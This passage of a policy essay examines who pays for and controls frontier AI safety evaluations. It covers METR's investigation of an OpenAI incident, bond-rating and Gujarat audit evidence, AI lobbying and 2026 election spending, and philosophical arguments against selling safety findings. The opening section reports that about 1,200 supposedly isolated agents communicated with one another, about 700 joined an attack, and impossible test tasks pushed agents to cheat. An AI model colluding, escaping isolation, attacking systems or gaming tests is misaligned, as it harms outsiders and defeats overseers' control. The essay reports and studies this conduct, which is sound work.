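The investigation's scope is better evidence that OpenAI's position affected it. On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published its own proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. Six of the seven agreed questions closely match that proposal, but three of the proposal's topics are missing: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

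The investigation was therefore narrower than the one METR had described a day earlier. The missing topics are the ones most likely to reflect on OpenAI as a whole, though the company may not have cut them to protect itself, since nobody could have answered all of these questions in the two days first planned. OpenAI also added the question of whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. This was sensible, and METR concluded that impossible tasks in the test had pushed agents towards cheating, but the question also shifted some attention from the models to the test.

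OpenAI's control over publication also affected the public report. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model in the attack. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, but the public cannot verify this.

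Critics argue that this was not an independent investigation in the usual sense. OpenAI could limit the questions, redact the answers and decline to invite METR next time, yet it still got good publicity for bringing in outsiders. When an aeroplane crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates under powers that the airline cannot withdraw. METR had no such powers, and it could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too.

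METR defends itself partly by saying that its findings were serious and that it stands by them. It reported that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also described OpenAI as forthcoming. When METR noted in a draft that its data were incomplete, OpenAI responded by inviting the team back and giving it a much fuller set of transcripts.

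But METR also wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and it admitted that fear of deterring developers from future investigations had influenced how it drafted the report. This is close to what Lessig describes, even though METR had a public-spirited reason for caution, took no fee and disclosed the influence to readers. Readers would need to compare the drafts to know how much the report changed.

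METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 raised a similar issue on a smaller scale. The agreement was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR approved the final text.

### Who paid for bond ratings

Other fields have better evidence on what happens when the party being judged pays. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for bond ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings with people who hadn't paid. AI safety reports are hard to fund for the same reason, because people benefit from them whether or not they help pay for them.

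In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds on which S&P had more to gain from generous ratings, because it expected higher fees or because the bonds were of lower quality. This is good evidence that the source of payment affected S&P's ratings, although it does not show which agency had been more accurate.

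The arrangement became far more dangerous with securities built from thousands of home loans. A few banks put together many of these deals. They could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most favourable, so an agency that was too strict might earn little. According to the American government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006.

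Those ratings were also bad because the agencies relied on poor data and did not expect house prices to fall nationwide. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistakes, so the 83% does not measure the effect of the issuer-pays model.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required certain polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories.

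The researchers randomly put about half of the plants under new rules and left the others under the old ones. They made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent teams to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

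Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent teams also measured particulates and found that 59% of plants broke the limit. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement alone.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is a modest change, but it means honest audits affected what the plants did as well as the information the regulator received.

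The experiment tested the four changes together, so we can't tell from it what central payment would have achieved alone. An auditor might have become honest because the plant no longer chose or paid him, or because he knew that another team might check his figures. The fixed fee might also have paid for work that some auditors had previously skipped.

### What carries over to AI

The incentive seen in bond ratings and Gujarat also exists when a frontier developer chooses and pays its evaluator. But AI evaluation differs from those cases in ways that make the problem worse in some respects and milder in others.

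| | Bond ratings before 2008 | Gujarat audits under the old rules | Frontier AI evaluation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the judge | Issuer | Plant | Usually the developer, for outside tests |
| Who paid | Issuer | Plant | Developer, donors or government |
| Who could do the work | Three main agencies | Many audit firms | A few specialist groups |
| How mistakes came to light | Defaults and losses | Repeat measurements | Incidents, or more tests |
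| Was it compulsory? | Often necessary in practice | Yes | Mostly voluntary |

Random assignment worked in Gujarat because many auditors could measure smoke. Very few groups can test whether a frontier model helps people make biological weapons, so random assignment might have only one or two evaluators to choose from. The shortage also gives a good evaluator some bargaining power, since a developer that wants a credible report cannot easily replace it. But there are also only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator that offends one loses much of its potential work.

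Concern for their reputation may also restrain AI evaluators less than it restrains rating agencies. Investors eventually learn whether a bond has defaulted. But if an evaluator wrongly reports that a model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon, years may pass without an attack that exposes the mistake, leaving the evaluator's reputation intact. Repeat testing could expose some errors sooner. A second team can rerun an automated test of a model's hacking ability, much as the teams in Gujarat repeated a measurement, if the developer lets it use the same version of the model. But checking an expert's judgement of a model's laboratory advice would take another expert.

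The biggest difference is that Gujarat's plants had to accept an audit, while a frontier developer can usually turn an evaluator away. It is still worthwhile to stop developers from paying their evaluators, especially when the evaluator is a firm like Accenture with other business to protect, but developers could still refuse to be evaluated.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer hires its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules. Illinois may get better results than Gujarat did if its auditors are more careful about their reputations or face stricter supervision. Someone will have to repeat part of the auditors' work to find out, because the auditors' reports in Gujarat gave little sign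 of how many plants were breaking the law.

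## Lobbying, election spending and the writing of the rules

Illinois legislators let each developer hire its own auditor. Companies with a stake in such decisions can lobby legislators and help elect candidates who agree with them. Most of this is legal, and some of it is useful because legislators need to know how a rule would work in practice. It can also lead to regulatory capture, though people often use that term for any rule a company helped shape.

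### What counts as capture

The classic account, economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argues that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products or fixed prices. In return, it can help politicians get votes and money.

A hypothetical example shows why a small group can win. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to each of five companies and costs 100 million people $6 a year each. The public loses $600 million and the companies gain $500 million, so the rule does more harm than good. But each company has reason to spend millions defending it, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save $6.

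Stigler tested his theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed for their freight, and farmers with trucks wanted high ones. States with more farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads. So did states where railways carried goods farther, since trucks were less of a threat over long distances. The pattern suggests that the limits followed private interests, but it doesn't show that the public was worse off.

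Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as a process in which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter's test requires an investigator to show three things:

- what the public interest is, in terms that others can challenge
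- that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's
- that the industry pushed for the shift, and that its push plausibly caused much of it

Capture is *weak* if the rule still does more good than having no rule, and *strong* if the public would be better off without it. Carpenter also describes *corrosive* capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened or removed. Stigler was more concerned with industries that use rules against their competitors.

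Lobbying can fail to change policy. In the first half of 2025, eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying while Congress considered a bill that included a ban on state AI laws, according to Amelia Minkin of Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The industry strongly backed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

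A developer can change a rule through expert advice without capturing the regulator. If a developer told a regulator that a cap of 2.5 million tokens was too low for a hacking test, UK AISI's results would support the claim, and raising the cap would improve the test. If the developer persuaded the regulator that four days were enough for any outside evaluation, most of the evidence from evaluators would contradict that claim, which would be a reason to suspect capture.

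A company may favor a rule that is also good for the public. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear about AI. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, but that law's heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so it is a poor way to keep out small competitors. To support the accusation, Sacks would also need to show that the law made the public worse off.

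### How companies reach policymakers

A 2024 RAND study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, is a useful early account of how companies might influence AI policy. The researchers interviewed 17 experts, who mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

| Channel | Experts who raised it | How it works |
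|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby officials and campaign for their views |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for money, data or compute |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials learn about their products |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to people they admire |
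| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence how journalists cover AI |

The counts show what a small group of experts worried about, but don't measure how often each channel works. Several channels have become easier to see since then. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang joined a White House advisory council on AI. So did the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has a large stake in OpenAI. All three can advise on which problems deserve attention before anyone drafts a rule.

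Former officials can also give a company contacts and knowledge of how government works. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed seven lobbyists, three of whom had held government posts. One was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another worked for a member of Congress until January 2026. Such experience is common among lobbyists and doesn't show that any official gave Anthropic special treatment.

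Experimental evidence suggests that donors get better access to Congress. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Everyone who would attend had donated to campaigns, but the group told only some offices, chosen at random, about the donations. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to meet people they knew to be donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

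### Federal lobbying in 2025 and 2026

American law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg's figures. Alphabet spent $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million, about seven times its 2024 total. Anthropic spent about $3.1 million.

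The 2026 figures below combine Issue One's analysis of the second quarter with first-quarter figures that Tech Oversight, another advocacy group, took from Issue One. Anthropic's first-quarter figure instead comes from its own filing.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | About $3 million |
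| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

From July to September, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying in Washington, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to the filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These were quarterly records for all three. Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with theirs.

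Lobbying is cheap for these companies. Anthropic's record quarterly lobbying spending was about 0.02% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the same three months. But Meta spent nearly twice as much on lobbying in 2025 as METR received from donors in 2024. The six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. Not all of this lobbying concerns AI; Meta, for example, also lobbied on the Kids Online Safety Act.

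The filings give one total for all subjects, so they don't show how much a company spent on safety rules. Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists AI oversight and standards alongside export controls, health care, energy and military procurement. OpenAI's third-quarter subjects included assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that listing a bill doesn't reveal whether the company supported it, and that spending doesn't show that a decision changed.

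### The November 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. A *super PAC* is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The spending and win figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
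| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other safety advocates |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

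Public First Action, the non-profit linked to Public First, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But Anthropic barred the group from using the first $20 million it gave to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. That money could still help indirectly, by paying for public campaigns that other donors would otherwise have had to fund. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei separately gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

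Meta concentrated on state politics. It pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two new committees in 2025, according to Issue One, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that it planned to spend $65 million. Federal election records don't fully cover state races, so the totals for the two national networks leave out most of Meta's spending.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. The winning candidates Public First backed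 included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

Leading the Future's 41 wins could reflect its choice of likely winners rather than the effect of its money. A network that backed 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning each and eight with a 40% chance each would expect about 41 wins even if its money had no effect. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

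Primaries are also hard to interpret. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent, Aaron Flint. Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times that he could not compete with that kind of money (*'I got crushed'*, 2026). But Trump had endorsed Flint, Leading the Future's candidate in Montana, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Flint lost the general election in November.

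Even if a donor's money helps a candidate win, the candidate may not do what the donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. Donalds later supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

Election spending can also influence politicians who never receive any of it. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and this effect would not appear in a count of election wins. The spending could also have the opposite effect, because voters' views of AI worsened during the year. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

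Opponents of regulation have a further advantage because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the Senate, so a network that opposes a new safety law needs only 41 senators to stop it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method.

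| Subject | What companies had sought | What the Accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who could publish without editorial control | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated right to publish |
| Binding rules | Anthropic favoured stricter regulation; OpenAI had offered cooperation in return for regulatory relief | No binding rules, though the text accepts that laws may make sense later |
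| State laws | OpenAI wanted only federal regulation; Anthropic supported some state laws | No power to override state laws |
| Cooperation between competitors | OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection | Regular meetings on standards, with no legal protection |

To apply Carpenter's test, suppose the public interest requires that someone not chosen by the developer check the most capable models, and that the public learn about serious findings. The Accord falls well short of this. But federal law did not require outside evaluation before the Accord either, so the companies' promises are a small improvement on existing law.

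The Accord would look more like capture if it had replaced a stricter rule. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to companies as "police yourselves". It is unclear whether Congress would have passed a stricter law, and Trump had his own reasons to prefer light regulation. The companies clearly took part and got an arrangement they could accept. To show capture, an investigator would need evidence such as an earlier draft whose binding duties officials removed after companies objected.

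### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test case because the European Commission published several drafts before the final version of July 2025. The code explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals took part.

Developers had better access than most other participants. The Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs because the code would apply to them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that this access gave large technology companies a structural advantage and weakened the code. The chairs needed to know what developers could do in practice, but civil society groups had fewer chances to respond to what developers told the chairs.

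| Subject | What industry wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, opposed making it compulsory | The code kept it, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator |
| Risks to assess | Companies wanted narrower duties | Large-scale discrimination, which earlier drafts had included, is not among the four risks that every developer must assess |
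| Scope | Meta objected to measures that it thought went beyond the AI Act | Meta refused to sign; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed |
| Timing | Dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause | The Commission refused, and duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |

The public interest is easier to define here because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The change on discrimination moved the code away from that aim and reduced developers' work. It is the best candidate for capture, though it would be weak capture because the code is still better than no code. But industry pressure may not have caused the change, since researchers who cared most about catastrophic risks could also have wanted a shorter list.

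Industry mostly lost on outside evaluation. The exceptions could still weaken the rule considerably, because qualified evaluators are scarce and a developer might claim it could not find one. Whether they do will depend on how strictly the Commission checks such claims.

### When rich interests disagree

One reply to worries about capture is that rich interests oppose one another, and there is good evidence that they do. Public First reported spending more than Leading the Future, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told Infobae that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic has also spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in every quarter of 2026 reported so far. It supports strict controls on chip exports, which Nvidia has opposed. Such disagreements give legislators arguments and information from more than one side.

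When AI companies agree on a policy, legislators can't rely on one rich company to point out what is wrong with another's proposal, though agreement doesn't prove that the policy is bad. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Accord, and both want government help with energy and infrastructure. Developers have also supported California's SB 813, a bill on independent verification.

Control over evaluators' reports is the clearest example in safety review. Unnamed sources told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over publication in early October, though both companies disputed parts of that account. The evaluators and researchers who opposed such control had far less money than either company and relied mainly on a public letter.

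## Whether money should buy influence over safety review

In demanding that evaluators control their own findings, the researchers assume that nobody should be able to buy that control. That assumption needs an argument, because people often pay for a say in a review and nobody minds. A homebuyer who hires a surveyor can decide which rooms the surveyor inspects and keep the report private.

The main argument against letting money buy influence over AI safety review has four steps:

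1. Safety review helps decide what risks other people have to bear.
2. Such decisions should follow the evidence and treat everyone affected as an equal.
3. If money can buy influence over these decisions, they will partly follow wealth instead.
4. Influence over safety review should therefore be a blocked exchange, like a vote or a verdict.

A homebuyer who limits a survey mostly puts herself at risk, but a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model's help may never have used the model, and its patients had no say in the model's release. The word "helps" in the opening premise matters because OpenAI's leadership, not the evaluators, made the final decision about GPT-6 Astra. Buying influence over a review would put nobody at extra risk if the developer ignored the review completely, but a favourable report can reassure customers, investors and legislators even if it doesn't formally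 decide anything.

### Why some things should not be for sale

Four philosophers offer support for the argument, but they have different reasons for limiting what money can buy.

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer argued that different goods belong to different spheres, each with its own standard for who should get what. The standard depends on what the good means to the people who share it. Medical care should go to the sick and public office to the qualified. Money can fairly buy a better sofa but not a judge's approval. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of Walzer's chapter on money, lists "blocked exchanges", things money shouldn't buy, which include political influence, officials' decisions, criminal justice and exemption from jury duty. A safety finding belongs on that list if people understand it as an honest judgement about danger.

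Walzer's approach is weaker when a good has no settled meaning. AI safety review is only a few years old, and people could see it as a public inspection, a scientific study or a service to a client. In *Against "Complex Equality"*, Arneson (1990) points out that shared understandings can support unfair arrangements. He cites research on Chinese factories where Communist Party officials gave goods to loyal workers and employees generally accepted the practice. If everyone in the AI industry came to see evaluators as consultants who serve developers, Walzer would have less reason to object to a developer editing their reports, even though the people at risk would be no safer.

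Debra Satz avoids this problem by looking at what a market does to people. In *Noxious Markets*, a chapter of *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), she gives four criteria for judging whether a market is objectionable. A market can be bad enough on one criterion, or on several together, to be objectionable.

| Satz's criterion | One of her examples | Paid influence over a safety review |
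|---|---|---|
| Extreme harm to individuals | A grain market that leaves people starving | A softened report helps a dangerous model reach the public |
| Extreme harm to society | A market in votes | Rich people gain more say over risks that everyone bears |
| Weak knowledge or agency | Parents who sell their child's labour | The people at risk take no part in the deal and may never hear of it |
| Extreme vulnerability | A desperately poor person who sells something at almost any price | An evaluator needs access that only a few developers can give |

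The criterion about knowledge and agency probably fits paid influence best. In a later essay, Satz (2023) explains that agency can be weak when a deal affects people outside it. Two informed adults may agree to remove a paragraph from a report, but their consent doesn't cover the people the paragraph would have warned. How far paid influence meets the criterion about harm to individuals depends on the model. A softened report might do little damage if the system recommends films, but a great deal if it can help make biological weapons.

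Satz also discusses the *Titanic*, where a passenger's chance of a lifeboat place depended on their ticket. She cites the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's point that a captain with a guaranteed place might steer a riskier course. Officials and executives who decide whether to release a powerful hacking model could take similar risks if they have already used it to repair their own systems, because they have less to lose than a hospital that hasn't. This is a reason for caution about early access, though nobody has shown that protected users have pushed for riskier releases.

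Michael Sandel's main objection to markets would apply even if no one were poor or vulnerable. *What Money Can't Buy* (Sandel 1998) separates two complaints about markets that people often confuse. The first is *coercion*, as when a peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family has little real choice. Making the background conditions fair would answer this complaint. The second is *corruption*, by which Sandel means that buying and selling some goods degrades them, however fair the bargain.

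Sandel uses votes as an example. If elections only added up what people want for themselves, there would be no good reason to stop a voter from selling her vote for $500, since politicians already offer voters tax cuts worth as much. He concludes that voting must instead express citizens' judgement of the common good, and that treating a vote as private property damages that practice. A safety report similarly depends on the evaluator trying to find out what is true. Once a developer has paid to change the conclusion, the document may look the same, but it no longer serves its purpose. This holds even if two equally rich developers each buy a milder conclusion, because everyone else is still misled although neither developer has treated the other unfairly.

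John Rawls argued that a just society must guarantee the *fair value* of political liberties, which means that equally able and motivated citizens should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their wealth or class. An equal legal right to speak or stand for office isn't enough. Freiman, in *Equal Political Liberties*, quotes Rawls's account of an old objection to liberal democracy, that wealthier people usually "control political life" even when everyone has the same formal rights. Queralt and González-Ricoy, in *The Ballot and the Wallet*, also describe how economic gaps make political liberties worth less to poorer citizens.

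Rawls's principle fits some parts of safety review better than others. Whether a model attacks outsiders in 12% of runs is a question of fact, and giving every citizen an equal say in the answer would make no sense. Sandel's and Walzer's reasons are better grounds for protecting that finding from the influence of money. How much danger the public should accept in return for a useful model is partly a question of values, so citizens have a much stronger claim to equal influence over that decision and over the laws that assign it to a company or a regulator.

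If wealth were equal, Rawls's worry about rich and poor citizens would largely disappear. Satz would have less reason to worry about vulnerability, but the deal could still harm people outside it. Sandel would still object to buying a conclusion, and so would Walzer if people still understood review as an honest judgement. Redistributing money would therefore not make it acceptable to sell a safety finding.

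### Does a moral objection justify a ban?

The step from "this should not follow wealth" to "nobody may buy it" needs more support than the four-step argument gives it. Sandel warns that a ban can do more harm than the practice it prevents, and Satz accepts that regulation, better information or a guaranteed minimum is sometimes better than a ban. Rose-Ackerman (2018), writing about corruption in government, argues that calling legal but questionable conduct corrupt doesn't settle whether or how to outlaw it, and that treating it as equivalent to bribery can antagonise officials and citizens instead of motivating them.

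A ban on paying for influence would also miss rewards that aren't payments. Pierre Lemieux, reviewing Sandel's later book on markets for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objected that Sandel gives money too much importance. He wrote that people can still use long-term relationships that resemble barter to get some things that money cannot buy. Lemieux was defending exchange, but his point also applies to rules that cover only cash. A developer could stop paying an evaluator and still reward it with early access, useful introductions and friendly treatment.

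Satz observes that a secret ballot makes a contract to sell a vote unenforceable, because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. A developer can read the safety report it hoped to influence, and sometimes the draft, so a bargain over a report is easier to enforce than one over a vote. This is a practical reason for strict rules.

Still, there is a good case for completely banning payment for a particular conclusion. The benefits of review come from honest findings, so a ban would lose little of value. Satz's 2023 essay adds that people who sell their votes are selling something they don't fully own as individuals. An evaluator that assures the public about a model is in a comparable position, because its assurance is worth something only if other people can rely on it. The argument for banning every kind of payment is much weaker, as the strongest objections show.

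### Those who create a risk should pay for checking it

In 1972 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the principle that polluters should pay for measures to control their pollution. Defenders of company funding can make a similar argument about AI safety testing. If a developer earns billions from a model that might help criminals, it seems unfair to make taxpayers or charities pay to test its dangers. A developer that doesn't pay for testing also has less reason to avoid building models that need a lot of it.

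This objection disputes the premise that payment makes decisions favor the wealthy. Critics of purchased influence can accept almost all of it, because someone can be required to pay for a review without being allowed to choose the reviewer. In the Gujarat experiment, factories no longer chose their auditors, as part of a package of changes that led auditors to report more honestly.

Developers could reply that anyone who has to pay for an evaluation needs some protection against waste. An evaluator with a guaranteed income might order unnecessary tests or make careless mistakes. That is a fair reason to let developers challenge a charge, correct factual errors and see how their money was spent, all of which they can do without the power to remove a finding.

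### Developers know most about their systems

If safety decisions should follow the evidence, it may seem strange to limit the influence of developers, who have most of it. A developer's engineers know how they trained a model, which attacks they tried and what went wrong. An outsider with three days of access could easily mistake a harmless fault for a dangerous one, or miss a dangerous one.

The usual answer is that knowledge entitles someone to give evidence but not to decide. Courts let a defendant's engineer testify about a machine but don't put the engineer on the jury. A developer also has reasons to play down bad news, so evaluators need to be able to check what it tells them. If they can, the developer's expertise improves the review without giving the developer control.

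Money complicates this answer because it can buy knowledge. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks gave it information about Astra that a poorer developer could not have afforded to collect. Ignoring good evidence because it was expensive would make little sense. Arneson objects to Walzer that even if every sphere keeps its own standard of merit, the same people may rank highest in all of them. Similarly, a rich developer could win most technical arguments because it had run more tests, without buying influence over any evaluator.

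A rule against buying conclusions would leave that advantage in place. The best way to reduce it is to let evaluators see the full test results and repeat some of the runs. The developer's influence would then depend on whether anyone found mistakes in its evidence.

### Prices can ration slots and fund more of them

When places in a testing schedule are scarce, somebody has to decide which developers go first. Places could be given out in order of application, or an official could choose, which may favor developers with the best contacts. An economist might prefer to charge for earlier places, because the developers that lose most from waiting would pay the most to avoid it, and the money could be used to hire more evaluators. Drug companies already buy and sell the right to faster FDA review, and the buyer still has to prove that its drug works.

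Defenders of charging for faster review are right that selling an earlier decision is different from selling a favourable one. But the highest bid reflects how much a developer values time, and the public may care more about which model is most dangerous. A company about to launch a popular model with few dangerous abilities might outbid a poorer company whose model could help someone make a weapon.

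Satz's criteria don't settle this disagreement. She sets aside cases of extreme scarcity, where no amount of money or effort would produce enough of an urgently needed good, because those cases raise different problems for every allocation system, including lotteries. Testing capacity is scarce for now, but money can increase it if there are enough people to hire.

Economists have less reason to defend the sale of favourable decisions. Econlib's *Campaign Finance* describes political influence as a kind of marketplace that doesn't produce efficient policy, because the buyers' gains can be smaller than the losses spread over everyone else. A developer that bought a weaker safety condition could likewise gain less than everyone else lost.

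### Wealthy critics also fund scrutiny

A strict rule against private money would also hurt critics of AI companies. METR depends on large donations to test models without charging developers. Without rich donors, it might have to shrink, take developers' money or rely entirely on governments. Opponents of the four-step argument can therefore claim that wealth both strengthens and weakens scrutiny, and may do more to strengthen it.

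This is a strong objection to banning private support for evaluators. It is less convincing as an argument that rich people's influence balances out. Donors and developers may both ignore a danger that mainly affects people neither group knows well. A competition between billionaires can also leave everyone else with little say. Rawls criticised the idea of democracy as a contest in which each interest group gets as much influence as its money and organisation can win, and his criticism applies whichever side the billionaires take.

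A donor who wants more testing can fund it within the limit that applies to developers. Paying for an evaluator's staff and compute helps it discover things, but paying only if it finds something frightening would corrupt its work as surely as paying only if it doesn't. It is harder to judge whether a donor should choose the subject. A donor who funds only research on biological weapons affects which dangers the public will hear about, even without buying any particular finding.

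### Political spending and the First Amendment

Companies can also spend money to change the rules for safety tests, and in the United States the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers much of that spending. Congress limited election money after the Watergate scandal. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on contributions to candidates but struck down the limits on spending by candidates and independent supporters.

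The Court gave two main reasons for treating contributions and spending differently. A large contribution to a candidate might be part of a corrupt bargain, which was less likely if the supporter spent the money independently of the candidate. A limit on spending also restricted speech more directly than a limit on contributions, because reaching a large audience takes money. The Court also rejected the idea that the government could restrict some people's speech to make other people's voices relatively stronger.

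In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government could not stop corporations and unions from spending their own money on independent political messages. It held that independent spending does not create corruption or the appearance of it, and that a donor's access to a politician is not in itself corruption. Two months later, a lower court used this reasoning to allow unlimited donations to groups that only spend independently, which opened the way for super PACs. The networks that fought over AI policy in 2026 grew out of these decisions.

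Defenders of the decisions argue that a government able to limit campaign spending could protect itself from criticism. An AI safety group that wants to warn voters about a weak law needs money for advertisements, just as a developer does. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* (2001) emphasises the Court's view that only preventing corruption or its appearance can justify contribution limits. It also accepts that clean government means public office is not for sale. Even this defence of political spending therefore treats the sale of public office as a blocked exchange, and the dispute is about how much else to block.

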